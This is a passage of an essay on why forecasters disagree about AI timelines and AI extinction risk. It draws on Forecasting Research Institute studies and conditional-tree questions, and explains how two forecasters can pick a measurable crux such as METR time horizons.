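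Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on some of what timelines models forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A model of when powerful AI arrives leaves out most of what they disagreed about.

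Much of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The two groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group would have learned more from progress in AI safety research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power.

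Participants in the experiment searched for cruxes but didn't swap inputs in a set of equations. The experiment was about catastrophe, and the organisers chose people whose views were far apart. Two forecasters who already accept the same timelines model should do better, as the AI Futures Project team did. But the larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

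Scientists who work with their opponents report more success. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They seldom gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem, and most thought the finished work was very high quality. Most of these projects ran a new study that both sides helped design, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do. The sample also left out anyone who had given up on a collaboration.

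### Better questions from conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Participants had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened. This produced a tree of conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to write 75 questions with definite answers.

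Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The value of a question depends on both. A question about an event that would greatly change a forecaster's mind but almost certainly won't happen has little value, because the forecaster expects to learn very little from the answer.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That is a large improvement over a weak starting point. As a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told the answer about extinction itself, these questions scored:

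| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular platform questions | 0.28% |

McCaslin and colleagues point out that the people who write questions for the platforms aren't trying to make them informative about extinction, so the comparison is fairly easy to win. The method also took a lot of work, and the scores depend on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds. The researchers plan to check those predictions as the questions resolve. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts.

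### Disagreements that a swap can't reach

Swapping values requires both forecasters to accept the model's equations. Kwa's simpler model for METR has no time horizon, so he and Lifland can't swap values for the required horizon. They could instead swap whole components, for example by running Kwa's automation curve inside the larger model. They could also have both models forecast something measurable, such as next year's coding uplift.

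People without a model of their own can use someone else's. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question, entering one's own probabilities, and seeing what forecast results. It argues that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. It also warns that people often break questions down differently, so a question that is central to one person's thinking may play no part in another's.

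The superforecasters' 35% and 3.75% show another way swapping fails. People can be less willing to change a conclusion than any of its inputs, and they may have good reason if they have seen many models presented with confidence fail. A quick test before swapping any inputs is to ask each person what they would do if the other were right about the most important one. If they would keep their date and adjust some other number, that input isn't a crux for them.

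### Choosing a crux

For a crux to be useful, people must be able to measure it, and the two sides must predict different results. The second condition is easy to overlook because a question can be very informative to both sides without being expected to bring them closer.

To show how informative their better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe two hypothetical participants. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The other starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Each thinks their event has a 20% chance. Suppose it is the same event. If it happens, the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 3, but if it doesn't, the gap grows to 29. The expected gap is

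0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24

which is the same as it is now. This isn't a coincidence. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of their possible future ones, so if both sides give the event the same chance, the average future gap equals the present gap. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

Ana and Ben do disagree about something testable. At her doubling time, the longest time horizon will reach about 330 hours by the end of 2027, and at his it will reach about 98. They could therefore ask whether it will pass 200 hours by then. Ana might give this an 80% chance and Ben 20%, with these forecasts for full coding automation before 2030:

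| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 68% | 22% | 46 points |
| If the horizon passes 200 hours | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| If it doesn't | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

Either result nearly halves the gap, but only if Ana and Ben both write down the last two rows in advance and stick to them. Otherwise Ana can dismiss a low figure as a problem with the benchmark, and Ben a high one as a temporary burst.

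Ana and Ben also have to agree on what to do if the measurement changes. METR switched to harder tasks in 2026, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that the cost of long tasks would make METR more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027. They could name a replacement, such as coding uplift measured in a controlled trial, and write down their forecasts for that too.

Their other disagreement, about the required horizon, will take longer to test. If AI reaches a horizon of one working year and laboratories still need people for much of their coding, Ana's requirement was too low. Even at her doubling time, AI won't reach that horizon until October 2028.
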